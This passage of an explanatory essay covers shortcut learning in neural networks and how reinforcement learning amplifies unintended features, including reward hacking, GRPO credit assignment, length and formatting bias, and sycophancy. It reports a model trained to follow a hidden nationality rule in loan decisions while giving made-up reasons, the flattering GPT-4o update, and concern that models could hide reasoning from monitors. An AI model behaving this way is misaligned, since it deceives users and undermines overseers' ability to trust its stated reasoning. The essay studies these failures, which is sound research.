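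A nonlinear network does not reach the best weighting, perhaps partly because it can memorise the training examples it still gets wrong. In the experiment with the unreliable simple feature, Shah and colleagues' networks were right on 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples but on only about 95% of new ones. They had probably memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong. A linear model has much less capacity to memorise, so its errors continue to shift its weighting towards the better feature.

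Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical account. They consider a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Let a be the size of a feature's input and μ its average value in the positive class, which is larger for more predictive features. The difference between the network's sensitivity to feature 1 and to feature 2 then has the same sign as

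a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

When two features are equally predictive, the network always favours the one with the larger input. It should favour a feature that is right 85% of the time over one that is right 90% of the time once the first feature's input is about 1.24 times as large. In a linear network, the difference is always zero. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size, because the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure used, and the derivation relies on several approximations.

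Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. When the colours of a circle and a square were both predictive, a standard image classifier relied more on the larger shape, even if it was somewhat less predictive. Another experiment used pictures of birds against backgrounds of land or water. As they made the background more predictive, the classifier's accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more than the best possible classifier's would have. The classifier's accuracy improved when they removed parts of the background or its colour.

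### A shortcut against a harder signal

The theories so far treat a network as almost linear in its parameters, which leaves out much of what happens when a real network learns new features. In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar published *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, a proof that avoids this simplification. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This function, called XOR ("exclusive or"), is harder to learn than a linear rule because neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise.

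LaBonte and Muthukumar study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, training both of its layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh batches of examples. They prove that, as d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions. This takes about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

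In the proof, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output very early in training, then grows exponentially. The weights that detect XOR also grow in proportion to their size, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs (a factor of 100 for 10,000 inputs). By the time the XOR weights might have caught up, the network is already confident about most examples, so the error factor is tiny, as in gradient starvation, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

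The most important assumption is that exceptions are very rare. Their share must be much smaller than 1/log(d), so it must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The proof also requires small starting weights, large batches and a suitable number of hidden units.

If the share of exceptions stays constant, the shortcut's weight grows only until the network's confidence matches how often the shortcut is right, which is 90% if λ is 0.1. Beyond that point, errors on the exceptions push the weight back down, and enough error remains for the network to learn XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs and sufficiently common exceptions, several hidden units began to detect XOR after about 500 steps, while others continued to follow the shortcut.

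LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified model with a single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In this model, the number of exceptions determines how long the better feature takes to become dominant, and there is no threshold below which it never does. They have not proved this for a full network. The networks in the proof are also trained on new examples at every step, so they cannot memorise the exceptions, whereas the networks of Shah and colleagues probably did.

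### The dispute over texture

The best-known claim about a built-in preference was that convolutional networks favour texture over shape when classifying images. In an experiment first released in 2018, Robert Geirhos and others combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. People generally named the object with the outline, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more often named the one with the texture. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin. Many researchers concluded that the texture bias was inherent in these networks.

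Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion. They point out that the texture in the combined pictures included colours and pieces of outline. It also filled the background, so it took up more space than the shape. Participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

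In their own test, they weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than setting one feature against another, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using 9 squares to break up the overall outline and 36 to break up smaller parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives the share of original accuracy that twenty people and several networks kept. ResNet-50 is a common convolutional network, and CLIP ViT is a transformer trained on pictures with captions.

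| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks mainly rely on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that the older experiment may have counted this as texture. The two rows for ResNet-50 are the strongest evidence against a fixed preference, because the architecture is the same in both but better training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the finer shuffling. Some other convolutional networks still depended heavily on local shape despite modern training, so architecture may matter too.

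The comparison between shape and texture is less secure. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, so a network would be expected to perform worse after shuffling. They acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges between the squares. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, which could make the results less representative of difficult pictures.

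They then trained the same kind of network on pictures from other fields. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so the reliance on texture may simply reflect what is useful in the task. These differences are hard to reconcile with a universal ranking in which texture is always the easy feature, as is the earlier finding that Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture in artificial images.

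### What makes a feature easy

The disagreement over texture shows a weakness in the general argument. If "easy" only means "whatever the network ends up using", the claim that networks use easy features is true by definition. Hermann and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning with their bird pictures, where they first infer that the background is more available because the classifier relies on it too much. They then tested this independently by changing the background's size and colour.

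Other experiments measure, before training, how easy each feature is to learn. Shah and colleagues count the pieces in a decision boundary, and Hermann and Lampinen test what a linear classifier can decode from an untrained network. These measures yield predictions that experiments could disprove. The measures may not always agree, and none yet reliably ranks the features in an arbitrary photograph or piece of text. The evidence for the bias is therefore strongest where researchers built the features themselves.

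A network may still represent a feature that it does not use. Hermann and Lampinen found that training often weakened the less favoured feature without erasing it. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks partly separate misleading features from others, and that how well they do so depends on their architecture. Methods that correct a shortcut by retraining only the last layer depend on the earlier layers still representing the better feature.

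A similar disagreement exists about animals. The Rescorla–Wagner rule implies that an animal never properly learns an overshadowed cue. According to Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis, the animal learns about both cues, and they compete later, when it has to respond.

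## The view that reward strengthens whatever was present at success

In classical conditioning, the animal's behaviour has no effect on the outcome. When a learner instead earns rewards by acting, some of what it was doing when it succeeded may not have helped. On this view, the reward strengthens that behaviour anyway.

### Superstition in the pigeon

The psychologist B. F. Skinner tested the idea on hungry pigeons in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). At regular intervals, typically 15 seconds, a hopper gave the bird access to food for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise around the cage, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

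Skinner thought these habits started by coincidence. The bird happens to be doing something when the food appears and tends to repeat it, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food arrives. One bird acquired a sideways hop, and after Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out. The hop returned when he resumed the timed feeding. But after he let the hop die out a second time and resumed the feeding, the bird began to walk around the cage instead, as one might expect if chance selects the habit.

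Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Early in the interval, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings, but these activities rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one activity and usually continued it until the food came. In all four birds, that activity eventually became pecking, mostly at the wall that held the food hopper.

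Coincidence does not easily explain how pecking developed. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the hopper opening, so food most often arrived while they were doing this. The behaviour then stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it, although on Skinner's account it should have grown stronger. One bird never pecked in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in its eighth. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that reward selects among behaviours that an animal already produces for other reasons, such as the expectation of food.

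Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed four pigeons at Skinner's 15-second interval and found that they behaved almost identically. From the first two sessions, the birds stepped from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. If accidental pairings with food had produced these habits, they should have differed from bird to bird. None of the birds pecked the wall, which also counts against the idea that they were directing their normal response to food at it. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it, much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. They concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of the species' normal search for food.

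Skinner maintained his view. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's website, he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. The later experiments make accidental reward a poor explanation for most of what the birds did, but they do not show that it never strengthens a habit. Timberlake and Lucas found that rewarding particular responses could modify the birds' behaviour within limits.

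### How a policy gradient assigns credit

For a language model, the rule that links reward to behaviour is known exactly, so the claim can be checked by calculation. Policy-gradient methods change the model's parameters θ after each rollout by

Δθ = ε · A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the word at position t, and π is the probability the policy gave that word after everything before it. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that makes the word more likely. A is the rollout's advantage and ε is the step size. Training adds up these changes over many rollouts.

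Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for RLVR, uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task as the baseline and scales the result. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The earlier example of four successes in eight attempts then gives advantages of +1 and −1 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight succeed, GRPO sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A GRPO policy would therefore have learned nothing from Skinner's clock, because every attempt would have earned the same reward.

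*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that, because A is the same for every word, training reinforces irrelevant preamble and filler as much as the step that led to success. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that when an attempt reaches the right answer, "every single token gets upweighted", including the wrong turns. 1a3orn suggests this effect as one possible origin of the strange words in some models' reasoning, and compares it to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

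### Why an idle word gains nothing on average

The common account is correct about a single rollout, but training combines many rollouts, including successful ones that lack the word in question. Suppose that at some point the policy can either write a verbal tic or leave it out, and that the choice has no effect on the reward. The tic has a score z, which determines its probability by p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). When the policy writes the tic, the slope of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p. When it leaves the tic out, the slope is −p. If the average advantage is A in both cases, the expected change in the score, leaving out the step size, is

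p·A·(1 − p) − (1 − p)·A·p = 0

If 100 successful rollouts each have an advantage of 1 and a tic has a probability of 0.2, about 20 of them contain the tic. Each of those raises the tic's score by 0.8, for a total of 16. The other 80 each lower it by 0.2, also for a total of 16, so the net change is about zero even though every rollout succeeded.

If the average advantage is A₁ with the tic and A₀ without it, the expected change is

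p(1 − p)(A₁ − A₀)

On average, then, training changes the score of a word only if writing it makes a difference to the advantage.

Measurements on language models also contradict the simple account. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports that training did not reinforce most of the tokens in successful rollouts or suppress most of those in failed ones. The paper suggests that tokens found in both kinds of rollout receive opposite updates that cancel, while tokens more specific to successes are reinforced more strongly. The researchers estimated the value of tokens by having the model complete further rollouts. In both successful and failed rollouts, the tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher estimated values than those it had made less likely.

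Mistakes can nevertheless survive for some time. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) used a language model to mark local errors in the above-average rollouts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It found between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside such errors at the checkpoints it examined during the first 50 GRPO updates. Errors therefore continued to receive positive credit, but this may not have made them more common, because successful rollouts without the same errors would have tended to make them less likely.

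### How an idle feature can still spread

A feature can become more common because training favours the rollouts that contain it. In the earlier example, the tic appeared in 40% of all rollouts but in 60% of the careful ones. If training makes every rollout careful, the tic will appear in 60% of them, although its probability within careful rollouts has not changed. An observer who saw accuracy and the tic rise together might conclude that the tic was helping. This process alone cannot raise the tic's frequency above 60%.

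Chance can strengthen the tic further. In a group with four successes and four failures, the terms containing p cancel, and the tic's score changes in proportion to the number of successes that contain it minus the number of failures that contain it. For an idle tic, this difference is zero on average but often not in a single group. If the tic happens to appear in two successes and no failures, its score rises, and the next group starts from the higher score. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene with no effect on survival becomes common or disappears by luck. The random fluctuations are proportional to one over the square root of the group size, so making groups four times as large halves them.

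The reward does not reverse this drift, because the policy succeeds equally often with and without the tic. As p approaches 0 or 1, the tic appears in almost none or almost all of the rollouts, and p changes very little. A tic that has drifted to 99% therefore tends to stay there. Some training objectives, such as the one in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026), include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which pulls an idle feature back towards its original frequency, but usually not all the way. Drift also complicates experiments with random rewards, because a finite run can change a model even when its rewards carry no information.

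Among several correct options, the most common may also have an advantage that isn't luck. Suppose a policy writes one correct phrase with probability 0.4, another correct phrase with probability 0.2, and a wrong phrase with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so the correct phrases have an advantage of 0.4 and the wrong one −0.6. If each phrase has its own score, the expected change in that score is its probability times its advantage:

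| Phrase | Probability | Advantage | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.16 |
| Rare and correct | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

The common phrase gains twice as much as the rare one, although the judge rewards them equally. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that in an idealised version of this process, the most common correct option eventually takes over. Any wording that happens to accompany that option spreads too. The result depends on how one models the update. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), the probability of each solution changes in proportion to its current value, so the ratio between two correct solutions stays constant on average and changes only through random drift.

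*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO in a small artificial environment where each token had its own score. Three correct tokens started out equally likely, but random sampling broke the tie, and training ended with one dominant token. By then the policy almost never produced the other two, and a token that never appears in a rollout cannot gain from a reward.

Real models use the same parameters to produce many different words. An update that makes careful reasoning more likely can therefore also raise or lower the tic's probability, even if the tic's own contributions cancel. This may help explain why ChatGPT's goblin habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction. The effect depends on how the model's parameters are shared, so the formula for a single score cannot predict its size or direction.

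The position of a word also matters. The earlier calculation assumed that the tic could not affect whether the policy reasoned carefully. Suppose instead that the policy writes the tic at the start, then reasons carefully 75% of the time after writing it and a third of the time otherwise. The counts in the table of 1,000 rollouts would be the same, but the tic would raise the success rate from 40% to 65%. Its expected change in score would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06, and training would make it more common because it helps this policy succeed.

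Later training could make the policy reason carefully whether or not it has written the tic. A₁ and A₀ would then be equal, and the reward would stop favouring the tic but would not remove it. A word that began as a useful cue can therefore remain after it has stopped being useful.

### Vestigial reasoning

Caleb Biddulph applies this idea to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), he argues that much of this text may be "vestigial", meaning that it accompanied reward at some stage of training but the finished model doesn't need it. He had expected reinforcement learning to make the text efficient, so that every word helped.

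Biddulph describes two competing ways a model can learn to find an answer. It can write out the relevant consideration and then act on it, or go straight from the question to the answer in a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. At first, writing out the consideration may make a right answer more likely, so training reinforces it. Once the model can answer equally well without it, writing it out brings no extra reward. The mix of written and unwritten reasoning then stays roughly as it was when training converged. Biddulph therefore suggests asking why such text accompanied reward during training, rather than assuming that it helps the model now.

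His main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Andy Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess invented loan applications. Each application listed the person's age, sex, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. They instructed it to judge whether the applicant would repay, but rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

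The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application. Its stated reasons changed to suit the decision. When Arditi and colleagues showed it two applications that differed only in nationality, it called a $1,090 shortfall in income a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

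Biddulph predicted that the model would give similar answers if it could not reason first, and Arditi tested this by making each response begin with the recommendation. The model then followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would give about 50%, and the model kept between 48% and 63% of the lead over guessing that it had when it reasoned first. It had learned to get from nationality to a recommendation without writing out any reasoning, but it followed the rule much less reliably that way.

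### Whether the loan model uses its reasoning

Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model uses its reasoning when it has any. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the application, left the reasoning unchanged, and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so in most cases the model followed the old reasoning rather than the new nationality.

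This is an intervention in the sense of the do-operator, and it shows that the favourable or unfavourable wording of the reasoning influenced the decision. The two tests are compatible, because a model can rely on a text even if it could partly do without it.

Commenters disagreed about how much the 85% proves. One argued that the model had effectively decided before it began to reason, and that the text was a convenient record of the decision. If so, reliance on the text would fade with longer or more varied training. Another pointed out that the reasoning often ended by saying whether the applicant was likely to repay, which nearly determined the recommendation.

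Arditi then let the model add to the old reasoning before answering, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. When he deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new ending, only about 37% stayed the same. So the model could still respond to nationality while writing, and no single phrase near the beginning had fixed the decision.

Arditi and colleagues also trained models on other rules, including one that approved applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and one that did the opposite. After training, models usually cited the relevant attribute more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct answers beforehand, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Biddulph takes this as evidence that training reinforces reasoning that correlates with reward. But a model that mentions a high income will probably then approve the loan,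 so here the correlation may arise because the text affects the answer. The changes were modest, and the researchers call these results preliminary, partly because it was hard to define when a response had really used an attribute.

### Length penalties and unfamiliar tests

A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that vestigial reasoning would be common if developers penalised length, rewarded only outcomes and tested models on familiar inputs. The formula for the expected change supports the point about length. If writing an idle passage lowers the advantage by c, then A₁ − A₀ = −c, and training lowers the passage's score by p(1 − p)c on average. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably solve the problem, but warned that it might also lead a model to hide more information in fewer words, which would make its reasoning harder to monitor.

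The model had always been allowed to reason first in training, so the test without reasoning was unfamiliar to it. Biddulph attributes the lower accuracy to this change of conditions. The instructions alone changed accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, so the format matters, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the loss of useful reasoning. Briefly training the model to answer immediately could help separate the two, though it might also teach the model a skill it had lacked.

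The loan rule was also very simple. Another commenter asked whether vestigial reasoning would appear in something like a 20-line proof, which a model could not produce in one forward pass. Biddulph thought it would, because a model might learn to do five steps at once and still write out all 20. The loan experiment cannot test this, since its task never required more than one step.

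## The view that the judge itself rewards the wrong feature

On average, reinforcement learning does not make an idle word more common, because rollouts get the same reward with it and without it. But if the judge gives extra credit for the word, A₁ is greater than A₀, and training makes the word more common in careful and careless rollouts alike. On this view, the learner is working properly and the fault is in what the judge rewards.

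### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores r that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. They do this by minimising the average, over all pairs of answers, of

log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

This is the classifier's loss from the theory of gradient starvation, with the difference between two scores in place of m.

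Suppose raters compare equally good answers, one with a bulleted list and one without, and choose the list 60% of the time. If the list is the only difference that affects the scores, the loss is lowest when the formula also predicts 60%, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model is accurate here, because the raters do mildly prefer lists.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies that taste. RLHF maximises the score minus the penalty λ·D for moving away from the starting model, where D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the policy that does this best:

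π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / λ)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, y is a complete answer to the task x, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The gap of ln(1.5) multiplies the odds of a list by 1.5^(1/λ). If 20% of the starting model's answers contain a list, the best policy for each λ behaves as follows:

| Weight of the penalty, λ | Growth in the odds of a list | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
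| 1 | 1.5 times | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 times | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 times | 94% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 times | 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the policy puts a list in nearly every answer, even though the raters chose the answer without one 40% of the time. These figures are a limit, because real training only approximates the best policy. But the small penalty weights are realistic, since Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their main experiments.

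The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies. Testing how often each model ranks the right answer higher would not reveal the difference.

### When a good proxy stops working

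Developers choose a reward because it seems to go with what they want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this idea to define reward hacking. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

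Requiring a correlation rules out absurd cases, such as training a system on the negative of the true reward. That would also make the system worse, but nobody would choose it as a proxy. The definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows. Under an earlier, stricter definition, only a rescaled copy of the true reward could count as safe from hacking.

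One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards high average speed as a proxy. When all the cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues found such correlations in this simulator and three other settings (pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF). In all four, optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than at the start.

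For example, suppose that an answer's length is the sum of its information and its padding, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Length then has a correlation of 2/√5, or about 0.89, with information, so a rater who judges by length will usually pick the more informative answer. But padding is easier to add than information. If a policy pads every answer to the maximum length, the rater can no longer use length to tell an informative answer from an empty one.

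Under the definition, padding counts as reward hacking if it crowds out information, because the answers then become worse than the starting model's, but not if the information stays the same and readers don't mind the padding. The definition therefore covers serious failures but excludes a model that improves overall while picking up a bad habit.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that hacking often begins when an advantage has the wrong sign. Suppose two attempts at a task deserve rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. Their advantages should be +0.1 and −0.1. If the judge adds 0.3 to the weaker attempt because it contains a list, the advantages become −0.05 and +0.05, and training makes the better attempt less likely. They assume this mechanism and do not prove it. However, a training method that gives less weight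 to attempts whose advantages could easily change sign beat the alternatives in most of their comparisons, which is some evidence for the idea.

### Length

Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF could come from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has questions with human choices between answers, Stack has technical questions with choices based on upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with artificially generated preferences. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length,

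reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Language models standing in for human raters then compared each trained model with the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after normal RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
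| Win rate after normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight starting answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that ignored the content of the answers did about as well as one fitted to preferences. The raters' preference for length cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the starting model was longer than the average answer from the model trained on length, but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

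"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" traced the growth in answer length mainly to the reward models. Several changes to the reinforcement learning procedure slowed this growth, but answers still became longer than the starting model's, and reward scores on all three datasets correlated strongly with length.

A small imbalance toward longer answers in people's choices can grow slightly in the reward model, before any reinforcement learning begins. In the test data for a later paper, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), people chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs and the shorter one in 40%. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them in 80% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, but in only 59% of those where they chose the shorter one. These figures imply that the model scored the longer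 answer higher in about 64% of the pairs with unequal lengths, while people chose it in 59%.

A reward model is itself trained, so the earlier explanations apply to it too. Its training data may not separate length from quality, and length is probably easier to learn than correctness. Zhao and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with length for short answers, more slowly for medium ones, and irregularly for long ones, so the bias is not a fixed bonus per word.

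By 2026, the preference for long answers had reversed in some reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model did not reliably score the correct answer above the wrong one when their lengths were similar, but it usually did when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Correcting for length can also worsen other faults. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a model more overconfident.

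### Lists, bold type and confident wording

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained a feature such as bold type, removed that feature and asked each judge to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. Four of the six other judges chose the version with bold type at least 95% of the time.

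People showed some of the same preferences, though less strongly. In a set of conversations where users chose between two chatbots, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others. Both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold type, lists and exclamation marks, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 pairs of answers and removed every example that contained the feature they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the other did not, fitted a reward model and tested it on counterfactual pairs:

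| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model chooses the list | Reward model chooses bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

Even the largest addition was only about 500 pairs. The small number is less surprising because the researchers had removed all other examples with lists. The added pairs were therefore the only evidence about lists, and all of them favored lists. In ordinary data, which also contains rejected answers with lists, the same few pairs would probably have less effect. The figure of 57.5% is harder to explain, since that reward model's preference data contained no bold type. The language model it was built from may already have had the bias.

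When Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to train Llama-3-8B, its existing tendency to use lists and bold type grew stronger. They argue that such tendencies spread because a policy can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content.

Judges also respond to how confident an answer sounds. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but" to the start of some answers without changing the rest. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained against such a judge could get more reward by sounding certain, whether or not its answers were correct.

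### Agreement with the user

In this field, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and others that human raters tend to choose answers that match the user's views, so the bias is in the choices. Collecting more choices of the same kind would measure the bias more precisely but would not remove it.

The formula for the best policy shows when such a bias will grow. If the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point, the average amount of any feature f changes by about

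Cov(f, r) / λ

Cov, the covariance, measures how much the feature and the score rise and fall together in the starting policy's answers. For a feature that is either present or absent, it equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average score, which is the expression for the tic with scores in place of advantages. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a proof by Shapira and others that a covariance of this kind determines whether sycophancy increases or decreases. Agreement becomes more common if agreeable answers score higher on average, even if that is partly because they are also more polite.

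*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case with unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and concludes that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves rather than from a failure to model them. In practice, errors in modelling the preferences and in optimisation could make sycophancy stronger or weaker.

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which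 had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

Most of the tests before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices, the same kind of judgement as the new reward, so it could not expose the fault, just as new pictures with the stars in the same corners could not expose a network that had learned position.

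OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account includes no comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings, so the evidence that the ratings were to blame is mostly circumstantial. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Users may enjoy agreement, but few are likely to have wanted more mentions of goblins. Earlier models also overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examines learning from human feedback as a possible cause. The goblin case is unusual because OpenAI had access to the rewards and could check which ones favoured the word.

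After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the search. Both had become more common ("gremlin" by 52%), but the increase did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the Nerdy personality, whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

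OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured outputs with those words in most of the audited datasets.

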